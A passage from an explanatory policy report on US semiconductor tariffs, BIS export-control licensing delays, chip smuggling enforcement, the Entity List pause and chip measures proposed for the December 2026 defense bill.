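Stewart testified in the Section 301 case on Chinese chips on March 11, 2025, according to the Trade Representative's hearing transcript (2025). Officials were examining chips inside cars, medical devices and other products as well as chips sold separately. But the Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) limits the tariff announced that December to 18 categories of chips, chip parts and materials such as purified silicon. The tariff excludes finished products, so it is the kind Stewart had said would be ineffective. The added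 rate stays at zero until June 2027, and the Trade Representative must announce the new rate at least 30 days before it takes effect.

In January 2026, President Trump used Section 232 to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. The tariff applies to goods not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. It covers chips inside products, but not the older chips that concerned Stewart.

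The administration also raised the possibility of broader tariffs, with an "offset program" to reduce them for some companies (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*). A review that could have ended an exemption for US data centers was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In August, Ramesh (2026) reported in *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* that proposed duties would target consumer electronics and servers.

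Such duties could closely resemble Stewart's component tariff, depending on what they tax. On a $1,000 laptop with $200 of foreign chips, a 25 percent tariff would cost $50 if it applied to the chips and $250 if it applied to the whole machine.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned tariffs, while those that did not build there should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Stewart also wanted to reward American production, but under her plan a foreign router maker with no US factory could lower its tariff by buying American chips.

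The government has also used tariffs where Stewart asked for a tax credit. In August 2026 Trump imposed a 15 percent tariff on products made from polysilicon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026). The tariff may help American polysilicon producers, but it raises costs for companies that import those products.

In November 2026 the administration proposed tariffs on 14 economies to counter government-backed excess capacity, the problem at the center of Stewart's testimony. According to Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*, China would face the highest rate, 20 percent on top of earlier duties of about 25 percent. China's foreign ministry called overcapacity a "false issue". The administration had not yet published the rates for particular products, which would show whether the tariffs cover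 chips.

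## What has Congress heard and done about licensing, enforcement and the Entity List?

Congress has heard that BIS takes too long to process licenses, has too few agents to stop chip smuggling, and stopped adding companies to the Entity List in late 2025. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved more than 20 bills, many without opposition. Most were on export controls. By December, congressional leaders planned to put three measures into the annual defense bill. The three measures deal mainly with which chips and machines companies may sell to China, and less with how BIS does its job.

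Stewart's testimony left these problems aside, but Silverado's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, addressed licensing and enforcement before a House committee a year later.

### What Silverado told the House

Alperovitch appeared on April 16, 2026, before the House Select Committee on China, which can investigate but cannot approve legislation. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he argued that computing power will decide the AI race and that export controls have kept China short of it. He wanted BIS to grant no licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. He also asked for heavier use of civil penalties, technology to locate smuggled chips, and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, so that Chinese firms could not train AI models on restricted chips abroad.

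He proposed going much further than current rules by banning sales of "electronics of any type" to Chinese military end users, with no exceptions. He named the internet company Tencent as one of these end users, but the list he cited is the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. That list is separate from BIS's list of military end users and does not by itself require a license for exports. Taken literally, his ban would stop sales of even ordinary parts to some of China's largest consumer businesses.

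Alperovitch and Stewart agreed most closely on older chips. He shared her concern about Chinese leverage and warned of a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz", after the shipping lane that carries much of the world's oil. Both recommended component tariffs, giving domestic factories priority when equipment is scarce, and using the foreign direct product rule to bring allies into line.

He also said China imported $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, slightly more than the 2024 record Stewart had reported. The US share of China's equipment imports fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025. The decline supports the view that Washington cannot close the gap alone, although the US share probably understates American influence because US companies also build machines in Asia.

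### Slow licenses

Three weeks after Stewart testified, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Export Controls* (2025), a study of BIS's staffing and licensing. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, which is separate from export controls. The division that reviews licenses had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications BIS processed rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943.

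BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. It last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017.

The auditors also found problems in how BIS works with the Defense, State and Energy departments on applications. BIS keeps background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few officials in the other departments can open. Energy officials did not always know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing an application simply to start the formal dispute process, in which all the departments receive more information.

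Defense officials said that BIS, without consulting them, had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses. They discovered this while looking up past cases. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licenses and said those conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which were to plan its workforce, share information, consult before changing conditions, and agree on written guidance on conditions.

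Licensing delays then grew. On July 29, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent below its average for 2019 to 2023. Warren cited press reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, despite a 90-day limit for deciding them or referring them to the president. She also cited press reports that Kessler was adding to the delay by reviewing large numbers of documents himself.

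The letter does not establish the cause. Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its staff, and she asked BIS how many of its own employees had left. She also asked how many applications BIS had received. Without that number, it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a backlog. Still, a heavier workload does not easily explain longer waits in a year when BIS completed fewer applications.

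The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already voted on several remedies. Its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 bills approved on April 22. A bill from Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, to ensure "expeditious processing" of license applications passed 44 to 0. A bill to modernize BIS's computer systems, which might help with the scattered records GAO described, passed 39 to 5. The closest vote, 25 to 19, was on a bill that would let the secretaries of state, defense and energy submit proposed rules to an interagency board, giving their departments more say over policy that Commerce now leads.

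The main objection to faster licensing is that it can reduce scrutiny. Kessler (2026) made a version of this argument in *FY27 BIS Budget* on July 14, when he defended BIS's budget request before the same committee. He said that before the Trump administration returned to office, licenses were "being rubber-stamped", even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. That could justify longer reviews of risky sales, but it does not explain delays to routine ones, which cost American exporters business without an obvious gain in security.

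### Too few agents to catch smugglers

Recent criminal cases suggest that smuggling has become a large business. According to Alperovitch, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over the shipment of 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of more powerful Nvidia chips. In March 2026, it charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with diverting AI servers to China in a scheme that allegedly produced about $2.5 billion in sales.

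That sum is about 20 times BIS's annual enforcement budget. GAO found that the bureau's enforcement unit grew from 171 positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in 2024, much faster than its licensing staff. BIS also checks foreign buyers, before or after a shipment, to confirm that they are genuine and are using the goods as promised. It made 1,509 of these checks in 2023, roughly one for every 25 license applications it processed.

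Kessler told the House committee that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress for a much larger enforcement unit in fiscal 2027:

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler's best evidence that enforcement had already become tougher was a rise in penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, faced a $95 million penalty, and a case against the German manufacturer Bosch brought in $36 million. A few large settlements like these can sharply raise a yearly total, so the increase is a poor measure of how many chips still get through.

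The request would add 370 people to a unit of 299. The smuggling cases are a strong reason to hire more agents, but they don't show how many BIS needs, so Congress has reason to ask how BIS chose that number. In 2024 BIS gave GAO a document calling for more enforcement staff and technical experts, but did not share the model behind its figures. In his prepared statement, Kessler does not mention the long-term workforce plan that GAO had recommended a year earlier.

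The April bills would give those agents stronger tools. The committee voted 44 to 0 to raise civil penalties, and by the same margin to allow ten years to bring a case. It also voted 43 to 1 for a bill to reward and protect whistleblowers, and 41 to 3 for one to station more export control officers abroad.

Alperovitch favored civil cases because they require less proof than criminal ones. The government can also punish a company without a conviction, for example by revoking its right to export. Such penalties should work well against established companies that depend on American suppliers, but probably less well against a front company in Southeast Asia that can close and reopen under another name.

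For those cases he recommended the Chip Security Act, which would require technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips. The bill would give exporters, and potentially BIS, evidence of where chips had gone, but he stressed that it would not let anyone switch a chip off. Alperovitch did not think the requirement would burden chip designers, because his own method of checking locations needs no GPS receiver in the chip. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defense bill that protects American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

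BIS has acted on two of the main workarounds used by smugglers and buyers. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also addresses the remote access that worried Alperovitch by restricting chips for data centers abroad that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

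The new requirements will bring BIS more applications, which could lengthen the delays unless it gets more staff. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. This suggests that BIS does not fully control its own policy, in which case more money and staff would solve only part of the problem.

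### The pause in Entity List additions

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide together who goes on the Entity List. BIS's regulations let a majority add a company but require a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS added 185 parties to the list in 2013 and 465 in 2023.

Warren wrote in July 2026 that there had been no additions to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. A question at the end of her letter refers to four additions in 2026, but she probably meant the four regulatory notices she mentions earlier. She also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

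A long pause weakens the Entity List because companies can evade it by trading through new firms with different names. The pause also matters for the older chips that concerned Stewart, because whether a machine for making them needs a license often depends on who is buying it.

BIS had tried to make evasion harder with its September 2025 Affiliates Rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones. If two listed companies owned 30 percent and 25 percent of an unlisted chip-packaging plant, for example, the rule would treat the plant as listed because their combined share would be 55 percent. If one of them sold 10 percent of the plant to an unlisted investor, their combined share would fall to 45 percent and the rule would no longer cover the plant.

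The rule would spare BIS from finding and listing every subsidiary, but exporters would have to trace each customer's owners, which is difficult when ownership records are incomplete or secret. The Nexperia dispute also showed that automatic restrictions can suddenly affect a major supplier of car parts.

The rule remains suspended under the trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. BIS said it would consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the rule could change before it returns. China has likewise extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American companies and organizations for another two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

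While both the pause and the suspension are in place, a listed company can set up a new subsidiary that neither the list nor the ownership rule covers. Exporters still cannot legally sell to the subsidiary if they know the goods will go to the listed parent, but investigators have to prove that they knew.

In April the House committee voted 44 to 0 for a bill to speed up decisions on proposed changes to the Entity List. The bill would help if bureaucratic delay is holding up new listings, but it would do much less if the administration is avoiding them to protect the truce, because officials could quickly reject each proposal. The argument for holding back is that new listings could lead China to cut off rare earths again. Kessler did not discuss the pause in his prepared statement in July.

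Members of both parties are dissatisfied with the controls. Republicans sponsored 15 of the 22 bills that the committee approved in April, including the one on the Entity List. Warren is an original cosponsor of a chip bill by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill (NDAA) every year for decades, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add three proposals on China to their version of the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own versions of the proposals. The dates and votes for the first two proposals below come from American Compass, a conservative think tank.

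| Bill | What it would do | House committee vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months and set conditions on sales of other advanced chips | 42 to 2, January 21 |
| Chip Security Act | Require technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips | 42 to 0, March 26 |
| MATCH Act | Restrict more chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same | 36 to 8, April 22 |

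The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks sponsors in the Senate, is weaker than the total ban Alperovitch wanted. It would write into law the administration's existing ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia could still sell the older H200 to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main change is that for 18 months the president could not trade away the Blackwell ban in negotiations with Beijing.

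The MATCH Act is closer to Stewart's concerns because it deals with equipment and allies. But it targets China's access to advanced chip technology, while she wanted to restrict machines for older chips. It also relies more on pressuring allies than on offering them the tariff cuts she suggested. The Dutch government has promised to do everything in its power to stop the act. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

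By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last needed to attach them to the defense bill. The same day, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. Banks said afterwards that the hearing showed why Congress should act immediately (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

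The MATCH Act was less certain to stay in the package. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.
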